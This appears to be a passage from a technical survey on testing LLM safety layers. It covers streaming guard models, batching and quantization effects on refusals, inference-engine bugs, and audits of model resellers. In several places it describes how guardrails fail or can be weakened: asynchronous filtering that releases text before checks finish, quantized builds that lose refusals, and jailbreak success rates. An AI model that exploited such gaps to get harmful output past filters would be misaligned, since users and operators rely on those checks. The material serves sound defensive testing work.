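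### Guard models built for streams

Several research teams have trained guard models on unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two versions of one guard model. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges complete text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict after every token. To reduce false alarms, the team counted a streamed answer as unsafe or controversial only after two consecutive tokens received one of those labels.

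Training the streaming version required labels for prefixes. The Qwen team had several models continue each prefix and used Qwen3Guard-Gen to judge the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the prefix itself was already unsafe, without guessing what came next. The team marked the first token whose prefix met both conditions as the start of the unsafe part and gave every later token the same label.

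Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained their model, StreamGuard, to predict where an answer is heading. For a prefix *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the target is the expected harm of the finished answer:

*V*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ) = average of *O*(*x*, finished answer) over likely continuations

Here, *O* is a safety judge's score from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated its average from 16 continuations, four from each of four models. A model trained like Qwen3Guard-Stream may still classify the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" as safe, because it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score, because the likely continuations are harmful. StreamGuard could therefore stop an answer that would have turned out harmless and passed a check on the finished text.

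Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, a model that checks the text so far after each sentence, while the main model writes the next one. The user receives only sentences that have passed.

| Guard model | Accuracy (F1) | Detection of unsafe answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 80.4 on streamed answers | 89.9% on time, 2.2% late, 7.9% missed | 4.6% of harmless answers that resemble dangerous ones |
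| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 81.9 on streamed answers | 92.6% on time, 2.5% late, 4.9% missed | 4.5% of the same answers |
| SentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 88.7 on complete answers | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% of safe answers, averaged over five benchmarks |

The first two rows come from Kavumba and colleagues, who tested both models on the same data. SentGuard's figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not show that it is more accurate. On those benchmarks, Qwen3Guard scored 88.5 on complete answers, almost the same as SentGuard.

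#### The cost of judging early

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest streaming model averaged 81.1 on English answers, compared with 83.9 for the complete-text model of the same size. (The 81.1 is higher than the 80.4 in the table mainly because it includes a seventh benchmark, made up of output from reasoning models.) The gap ranged from 0.4 to 5.9 points across the seven benchmarks. It was 4.8 points on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the rest of the answer often determines whether it is safe. The two models were also trained differently, so missing context may not account for the whole gap.

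#### How soon a violation triggers a block

Kavumba and colleagues counted a detection as on time if it came before the end of the first sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. Their 813 test answers were all unsafe, so triggering too early did not lower a model's score. In 91% of them, the marked sentence was the first in the answer. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle answers that become unsafe later.

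Early detection appears to be harder on WildGuardTest, one of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues used. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged only 53% of its unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 89% for SentGuard. Some of the answers may not have become unsafe until after the second sentence. Written reasoning also slows detection. The Qwen team found that Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of the unsafe answers that included reasoning.

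Earlier detection can mean more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the likely continuations instead of the average, on-time detections rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms on harmless answers also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

#### Adding a second opinion

*FreoStream* adds a second stage to Qwen3Guard-Stream to reduce false alarms. When the first stage flags a token, another model predicts an outline of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both stages classify it as unsafe. The second stage runs in parallel, so it adds little delay, but a product that kept sending text while it ran could show users part of an unsafe answer.

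The researchers tested the guardrails on GPT-4o's answers to harmless but sensitive requests and to dangerous requests disguised by jailbreaks. All the guard models in this comparison had 0.6 billion parameters.

| Guardrail | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, on the prompt and complete answer | 17.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 28.4% | 17.2% |
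| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard blocked more than the complete-text version in both tests, as the rule for *S* and *C* suggests, although the two models were trained separately. FreoStream did better than both. It also retrained the first stage, which accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks. Without the second stage, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose back to 28.7%.

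These results make it hard to treat either mode as the standard of correctness. A complete-text check has more information, but its model may still be less accurate than one built for streams.

### The case for low delay and the case for full checking

NVIDIA calls streaming an essential part of modern applications. It argues mainly that people notice the wait before the first word, which it calls "dead air", more than the speed of the words that follow. It recommends streaming for customer-support agents and suggests that financial institutions use it with guardrails. In the same guide, NVIDIA says that checking each chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers, but the sample configuration has `stream_first` on, and NVIDIA concedes elsewhere that objectionable text may already have reached the user.

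Stopping early also saves computing time. On the five benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, SentGuard first flagged unsafe answers 5% to 27% of the way through, on average. Stopping there kept the main model from generating another 64 to 451 tokens per answer.

OpenAI argues for waiting until every check finishes because the user then sees no unsafe content. It recommends this for "high-assurance, compliance-critical scenarios" and streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters. The bank's support assistant fits both descriptions, since its customers want quick answers and its mistakes could disclose personal data. LiteLLM describes its own audit mode as "detect-and-log, not prevention". AWS makes an argument similar to OpenAI's for Bedrock's synchronous mode, which it considers more accurate because the guardrail scans every chunk before the user receives it.

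Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kelp* that checking a response after it is generated is too late if the product has already shown the text. They add that when the check has to be quick enough not to annoy the user, developers tend to choose a small classifier that misses subtle harms. Kelp instead reads the main model's internal calculations as it writes, adding less than half a millisecond per token. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of an external provider usually don't have. Kelp was also trained on the assumption that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful. That assumption suits a system that stops at the first flagged token, but it works less well when a later sentence changes the meaning of an earlier one.

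Holding back each sentence until it is checked may slow responses less than the argument suggests. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each SentGuard check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer. Running the checks while the model wrote the next piece added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second, a user would wait about four seconds for the complete answer but less than a third of a second for the first checked sentence. Checking by sentence still reduces accuracy, because SentGuard has to classify each sentence without the text that follows.

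Developers sometimes make this choice for reasons other than safety. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a toolkit used to build AI applications, addresses complaints that Azure's streams arrive slowly and in large pieces. One fix it passes on from users is to switch Azure's output filter from its default to "Asynchronous Filter", which releases text before the filter has finished checking it. A developer who makes this switch for speed also changes what users can read before the filter blocks a response. Testers should therefore record the filter's streaming mode with every result, since two runs of the same application may have used different modes.

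## How server batching and numerical precision change refusals

Server batching could cause the bank's assistant to refuse a request at noon and answer the same request at midnight, when fewer other customers are using the server. Any live comparison of execution modes will pick up these changes along with real faults, so a tester needs to know what causes them and how common they are.

### Why the same request can get two answers

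Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for every token.

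The order of the additions depends on the batch size because the software divides the work to keep the chip's many cores busy. Thinking Machines Lab explains that when a server has many requests, each core can compute a whole sum for one of them. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. In the example, a single core adding from left to right would get 1,000, while two cores would get 1,010 if one had the 1,000 and the other had both 4s.

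Thinking Machines Lab argues that chance differences in which core finishes first play no part when a language model generates text, although they are a common explanation for why the order of operations varies. A chip that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. A server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the other users send.

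Rounding rarely changes which token the model picks, because the most probable token usually has a clear lead. If rounding changes each token's score by at most *e*, the choice between the top two can change only if their scores are within 2*e* of each other. When the choice does change, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be quite different. The first few tokens often determine whether a reply is a refusal, so a near-tie there can change whether the model refuses.

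In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Most of these differences would not matter to a reader. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the load on SGLang and counted changes in final answers instead of wording. The answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the chips can also change a model's responses, especially for models that write out their reasoning first.

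### Making the answer independent of the batch

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A batch-invariant kernel gives each request exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Xin and colleagues state this condition for a whole system as *F*(*x*, *B*) = *F*(*x*, *B*′), where *x* is the request, *B* and *B*′ are any two batch states, and the model, hardware, random seed and settings stay the same.

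Thinking Machines Lab met this condition by always dividing a sum in the same way. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel using four cores would split the tokens into four groups of 250, and would split them differently if it used more or fewer cores. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

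The drawback is slower generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of its two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang. Another popular serving program, vLLM, also has one. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard ones. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the batch from influencing which kernel the server selects.

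vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta and operators have to switch it on, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Testers should check that it works on their own hardware. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the first version of vLLM's code and found that the outputs of every small model it tried still varied with the batch. vLLM has since listed many small models as tested. A tester who runs the server can turn this mode on to see whether a discrepancy disappears, but a customer of an external provider usually can't.

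### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes four linked studies of batching and refusals. All four used temperature zero and mostly small models of around one to three billion parameters.

#### Three models, alone and in batches

The first study gave three models the same prompts under different serving conditions, including batch sizes from 1 to 32, and produced 31,410 scored results. Some prompts tested safety, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse. Others tested capability, such as general knowledge questions, to check whether batching changes all kinds of answers equally. The label assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the capability comparisons.

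A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be genuine. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%, which is close to the uncorrected rate for capability. Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than refusals, so much of the apparent gap between safety and capability may have come from the scorer. The corrected rate is also uncertain because there was only one reviewer.

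#### Fifteen models

The second study pooled 127,224 records from 15 models. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not affect safety more than other behaviour. Most changes were towards caution, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

Flip rates differed much more between models than between the two kinds of prompt. On safety prompts, they ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not explain the variation. The best predictor was output instability, the share of answers whose text changed at all under batching, which correlated with the safety flip rate (*r* = 0.909). Some correlation is expected, because a label can't change unless the text does, and every change in text also gives the scorer a chance to make a mistake. Output instability is still useful because a tester can count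 changed texts without judging them, then look more closely at the least stable models.

#### Different neighbours in the batch

The third study kept the batch size at eight and changed the other requests in the batch. Across 14,250 records, Kadadekar found no overall effect on safety, but the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study. The server's records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The result rules out a large effect, but not one as small as batching seems to have elsewhere.

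Of the 31 flips in the main comparisons, 28 went from safe to unsafe, which is unlikely to be chance. But most flips in the 15-model study were toward caution, so the direction probably depends on the models and prompts.

#### Standard and batch-invariant kernels

The last study took 55 apparent flips from the first study and reran them on a single type of chip. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels flipped and 25 of the texts changed, but no label or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips.

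Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had flipped before, so the result does not mean that batching flips 40% of refusals. With the standard kernels, 33 of the 55 did not flip again, so a tester who sees a flip once may not be able to reproduce it. All three models in this test were small, and nobody has shown that the rates are similar for the much larger models that companies usually use for customer service assistants.

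If the corrected rate applied to the bank's assistant, 10,000 safety prompts would produce about 16 genuine flips from batching, and an automatic scorer like the one in the first study might report about 50. By contrast, a missing output check on streamed answers would let through nearly every canary. So batching is unlikely to hide a fault that affects every request, but it could easily account for a few flips among thousands of prompts.

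### Quantization can have larger effects

Kadadekar advises operators to check quantization first and batching second, because quantization had much larger effects in related studies on the same systems. Quantization alters the model's stored numbers, so it affects every request.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a related study, covers 51 combinations of model and number format. The six models had at most about seven billion parameters each. The formats included AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounding, and a series of formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Kadadekar looked for combinations whose measured text quality stayed within two points of the original model's, or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

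Nine builds met this description, including 7 of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. A company that checked only quality would probably have approved them. The llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than three points when the study's main judging model labelled the answers. A second judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and its labels confirmed that all the dangerous builds were dangerous.

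The largest falls may not be due to rounding alone. The build that lost 68 points, a GPTQ version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, also gained more than eight points on the quality measure, and rounding would not normally improve a model that much. The prompt format, for example, may also have differed.

#### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their quantized copies in two tests planned in advance. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply.

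With the usual 4-bit format of the software Kaya used, the results depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often when Kaya supplied the opening. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judging model, and Kaya's own labels gave a larger but less certain increase. The jailbreak prompts showed no clear change.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It had not become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.
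- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Let *W* be the original weights (the numbers learned in training) and *E* the rounding error, so that the quantized model has weights *W* + *E*. Kaya built models with weights *W* + *aE* for several values of *a*, including 0.5, 2 and −1 (which reverses every error). The change in behaviour was roughly proportional to *a*, and its estimated direction reversed when *a* was negative. Shuffled or random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The direction therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between quantized builds.

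Half of Llama's rounding error was enough to lower its compliance by 5.8 points. It barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

This dependence on the build may explain why the two quantization studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 and 21 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build showed no clear change, and the GPTQ build changed in the opposite direction, complying with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The prompts and judging models also differed, so the builds may not explain all of the disagreement. Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M. But Kaya found no measure that predicted which builds would change, and recommends testing each one against its original.

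#### Changes that cancel out

In the test with a supplied opening, Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Running the same unquantized model again changed nothing, so the differences came from tiny rounding errors affecting replies close to the boundary. Kaya concludes that a changed label on one prompt is not evidence of a real shift in safety behaviour.

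A server can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. This saves memory without changing the model's weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effect on 320 harmful prompts. In this table, a lost refusal is a prompt that the model refused with the ordinary 16-bit cache but complied with after quantization.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, 4-bit cache | Refusals lost at 4 bits | Refusals lost at 2 bits |
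|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% | 95.8% |

At 2-bit precision, most refusals disappeared. At 4-bit precision, the overall refusal rates changed little, but some models stopped refusing many prompts they had originally refused. Mistral-7B went from 114 refusals to 107. It lost 23 of the original refusals, so it must have gained about 16 on other prompts. A test report should include both the net change of 7 and the total of about 39 prompts whose outcome changed.

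#### Which to check first

The measurements support Kadadekar's advice for an operator adopting a quantized model. Some builds shift refusal rates by several points and a few by far more, while the corrected estimate for batching is a fraction of a point. The operator can also test a build once before release, and the result holds as long as the build and its settings stay the same, whereas batch size changes from minute to minute.

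The advice is less useful for comparing two execution modes. If the streamed and complete answers come from the same quantized model, quantization cannot by itself explain a difference between them, though batching still can. If different providers serve the two modes, the precision may differ without the customer knowing. So the first step is to find out whether both modes use the same build.

### Bugs in the software that runs the model

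Bugs in inference engines such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, the programs that load a model and generate its answers, can also change the model's text. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 929 bugs from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, using reports that developers had closed by December 2024.

| Symptom | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
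| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature does not work | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| The program hangs | 35 | 4% |
| Silent internal error | 12 | 1% |

(The numbers add up to 932 because some bugs had more than one symptom.) About 35% of the symptoms were not crashes, so a test that checks only for crashes would miss many of the bugs. The true share is probably higher, because users are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong answer.

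Liu and colleagues looked for signs that could serve as an oracle when nobody knows the right answer. They found five among the 102 bugs that produced unexpected text:

- garbled characters, in 37 bugs
- meaningless text, in 20
- different outputs from different engines or settings with all randomness switched off, in 17
- answers that were far too short or never ended, in 15
- excessive repetition, in 13

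Four of the five signs are visible in a single answer. A fluent, helpful reply to a request that the model should have refused would show none of them, so only a comparison could reveal the failure. Differences found by comparison are the hardest sign to interpret, because batching and precision can also change outputs without any bug.

#### Comparing one engine with another

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved errors in vLLM and SGLang that made answers worse without warning. In one case, vLLM's accuracy with Google's Gemma 3 model fell by nearly 30% on a benchmark. The faulty version calculated the total cost of a sandwich order as $100, while Hugging Face Transformers, a slower but well-tested program for running models, gave the correct total of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM had limited how far back in the text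 the model could look in too many of its layers.

In about half of the 70 cases, developers had compared the engine with another one. About 19% of the errors came purely from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. Ekka automates the comparison and tries to separate the two kinds of cause. It runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a trusted reference, matches up their internal components with the help of a language model, and calculates a ratio for each component:

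*R* = ‖*X*_T − *Y*_R‖ / ‖*X*_R − *Y*_R‖

*X*_T is the suspect engine's result, *X*_R is the reference's result at the same low precision, and *Y*_R is the reference's result at full precision. The double bars denote the size of the difference between two lists of numbers. The denominator is the error that low precision causes by itself, to which Ekka adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the suspect engine's error is about what rounding alone would cause. Ekka looks for the first component after which the ratio stays above 1.5.

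In Gu and colleagues' tests, 99% of correct components had values below about 1.4, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000. On 17 known errors, Ekka ranked the faulty component among its top three candidates on the first try 80% of the time. It also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and developers confirmed all four. The method needs a correct reference and access to the engine's internals, and it is poorly suited to bugs that appear only when several requests run at once.

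#### Faults that depend on other users

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, searched for bugs of that kind. Their tool, GRIEF, sends vLLM and SGLang many overlapping requests, randomly changes their timing, and checks for crashes, delays and altered answers. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10.

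In the most worrying type, the engine reused cached data from one request while answering another. One answer confidently gave a value from someone else's request. At the bank, a fault like this could put one customer's details into another customer's answer even if the model and every guardrail worked correctly. It would also come and go with server load, as rounding differences do, so a tester who blamed every load-dependent change on rounding would dismiss it.

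GRIEF separates the two by checking for a near-tie. It replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first position where the two answers differ. If *y* is the original token there and *y*′ is the replayed one, it calculates

Δ = *L*(*y*′) − *L*(*y*)

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in the replay. If *y* is still among the most probable tokens and Δ is below a small threshold, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless rounding. If the original token was much less likely in the replay, it reports a fault.

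Neither Ekka nor GRIEF measured refusals, but a tester who can see token probabilities could apply the near-tie rule to a flip between execution modes. If "I" and "Sure" were almost equally likely as the first word, rounding is enough to explain why one mode refused and the other complied. If "I" had a probability of 99% in one mode and the other mode still began with "Sure", the tester should look for a bug or a difference in the prompt or model. The rule can miss a fault that first appears at a near-tie, so a flip that keeps recurring in one mode deserves investigation even if the first words were close in probability.

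## The same model served by different providers

Suppose the bank moves its assistant to a cheaper provider that sells a model under the same name. The bank's prompts and guardrails stay the same, but another company now runs the model and may have altered it or added its own checks.

Customers may switch providers to save money or get faster responses. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market with data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to hosted models. AI Ping listed 29 providers in the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The researchers, who belong to the AI Ping team, calculated that choosing among providers instead of buying directly from the developers would have cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by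 37.8% and raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. They did not check whether the answers were equally good.

### What can differ behind one model name

An endpoint is a model offered by a particular provider. Two endpoints with the same model name can differ in at least seven ways.

| What can differ | What a provider might do | Part of the safety layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or precision | Quantize, fine-tune or replace the model | Yes, to the extent that the weights produce the model's trained refusals |
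| Prompt template | Arrange the conversation differently before the model reads it | No, but it can change whether the model refuses |
| Decoding code | Ignore or misapply settings such as temperature | No, but it can change whether the model refuses |
| Hidden system prompt | Add its own instructions ahead of the user's message | Yes, if the instructions cover what to refuse |
| Added content filter | Check prompts or answers with its own classifier | Yes |
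| Context limit | Accept less text at once | No, but cutting a long conversation to fit could remove safety instructions |
| Error handling | Report a block as an error, an empty reply or a normal answer | Yes, when the error is the result of a block |

Added filters are the clearest safety difference between providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a classifier on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, that screens images sent to Anthropic's Claude models for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own controls. The same image could therefore be accepted through one provider and blocked through another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's official app adds filters to its R1 model that can interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's trained behaviour without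 those filters.

A system prompt can affect refusals as much as a filter can. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four system prompts on 36 questions about protein design. Refusal rates varied across the prompts by 27 to 87 percentage points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, but by less than 7 points for two Claude models. A provider that added a sentence to the system prompt without disclosing it could therefore change one model's refusals a great deal and barely affect another's.

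Blocked requests are hard to count because providers handle errors differently. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that when Azure's filter stopped a request to OpenAI's o4-mini, it returned error code 400, which normally means that a request was malformed. The paper counts this error as a refusal by the provider. Other services send an empty reply or mark the answer as stopped for safety, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates these "service-level refusals" from refusals written by the model. Li and colleagues found that an interface can also fail by returning the wrong error code or an error with no message, so a tester who counts every failure as a block will include some ordinary faults.

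### Model Equality Testing

A customer usually cannot inspect any of these things and has only the answers to go on. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to use answers to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Their test compares the provider with a trusted copy, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
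2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the provider, with the same settings.
3. Calculate a distance between the two collections of answers.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = *E*[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] + *E*[*k*(*w*, *w*′)] − 2*E*[*k*(*z*, *w*)]

Here *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *w* and *w*′ are two answers from the provider, and *E* means the average over all such pairs. The function *k* scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a score that counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same character.

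The formula measures whether answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 60 positions on average, two from the provider at 70, and one from each source at 55. Before any scaling, the MMD is 60 + 70 − 2 × 55 = 20. If both sources served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

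Two sets of answers from the same model will differ a little, so the tester needs a threshold. One method is to mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed distance. If the tester flags an endpoint only when *p* is below 0.01, an honest provider will fail about one test in a hundred.

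#### Nine providers and four Llama models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both, because running a model at 16 bits is common. They used Wikipedia fragments for all four models, and added programming problems and general instructions for the two smaller ones. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran each test on ten samples and required at least half to fail.

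The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. It flagged none from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra or Together. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

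These audits cost less than a dollar per set of prompts, even for the most expensive endpoint. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models only about 77% of the time in the median case. It was better at detecting a completely different model, and it could usually detect fine-tuning even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

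That last result is useful for safety because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a tester could detect the fine-tuning without sending any harmful prompts. But the test would not show whether refusals had changed. It would also miss an added filter, since Wikipedia fragments and programming exercises contain nothing for a filter to block.

### Testing resellers with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

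Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no published weights, so a tester has to use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of companies that resell access to such models and might substitute a cheaper one to save money.

The test relies on obscure facts with numerical answers, such as a measurement of a little-known astronomical object. Every model gets well-known facts right, while a model asked about a fact that is too obscure gives a different guess each time. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering in the same way, often wrongly, and other models answer differently. The researchers had the reference model propose candidate questions and kept those it answered consistently. Where useful, they also dropped questions that a cheaper model answered in the same way.

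They then asked the reference model the questions again to see how often it contradicted its earlier answers. From this they calculated *p*₀, a cautious estimate of how often it does so (the upper limit of a 99% confidence bound). If *k* of the *n* usable answers from a reseller's endpoint differ from the reference, the test calculates the probability of at least *k* differences if each answer differs with probability *p*₀. It flags the endpoint if that probability is below 0.05.

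In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and it raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. On 11 real resale platforms, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of these were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit, and the other two as GLM-4.7. Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of the questions when accessed through the reference route. On one platform, the endpoint sold as Sonnet differed from the reference on 43.8%, which is hard to explain by chance. Other cases were much closer, including two Opus endpoints that Fang and colleagues marked as near the threshold.

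Price seems to matter. Seven platforms sold both Claude models at a lower and a higher price. The test flagged Opus on five of the seven cheaper tiers but only one of the more expensive ones. This fits the theory that some resellers substitute cheaper models, though Fang and colleagues say that identifying the cause would require other evidence.

They also tested Model Equality Testing on endpoints that served the right model, after changing the temperature or adding ordinary instructions, such as a role in customer support. It flagged 29 of 30, while their own test, which is based on obscure facts, flagged none. Those 29 are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know whether a reseller is cheating, but they may not be for someone testing a safety layer, because a hidden system prompt can change what a model refuses. The test based on obscure facts is designed to be unaffected by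 such instructions, so an endpoint can pass it and still have a different safety layer.

### When an endpoint disagrees with itself

Both tests allow for random variation in the reference. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, September 2026) shows how large that variation can be. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether one model could tell from a partly finished solution whether another model would get an arithmetic problem right. Before starting, they preregistered how consistent the judging model had to be, so they could not relax the requirement later.

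The judging model failed the repeatability requirements in both of their campaigns, so they never reached their original question. In the first, they repeated some measurements within the same period and compared the resulting rankings of candidate solutions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.400, against a required 0.90. In the second, they sent identical requests the next day, and agreement was 0.78, against a required 0.99. Every request had arrived intact, and the information returned with the answers showed no change.

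The researchers then tried several remedies:

- Repeating the requests on the same day gave an agreement of 0.805, compared with 0.800 on different days, so the variation did not come from gradual changes to the model.
- Four providers in three jurisdictions had similar problems, with median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. None of the technical details that the providers returned, including a "system fingerprint" field, predicted which would be more consistent.
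- Running a model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels helped while the server was quiet, but sending many requests at once increased disagreement 8.4-fold.

The last result is surprising because batch-invariant kernels are supposed to keep load from affecting the output. It is a good reason to test a server with these kernels under realistic traffic before relying on it as a reference.

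The study made 52,988 request attempts, but its main results rest on far fewer comparisons, including 31 groups of tasks and 100 replayed requests. The task was also unusually hard to repeat, because the judge ranked ten candidates, many of them almost tied, and a tiny rounding difference could change the order. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks were close to a worst case. A choice between refusing and complying should usually be more stable, as Sonnet's answers to the selected factual questions were.

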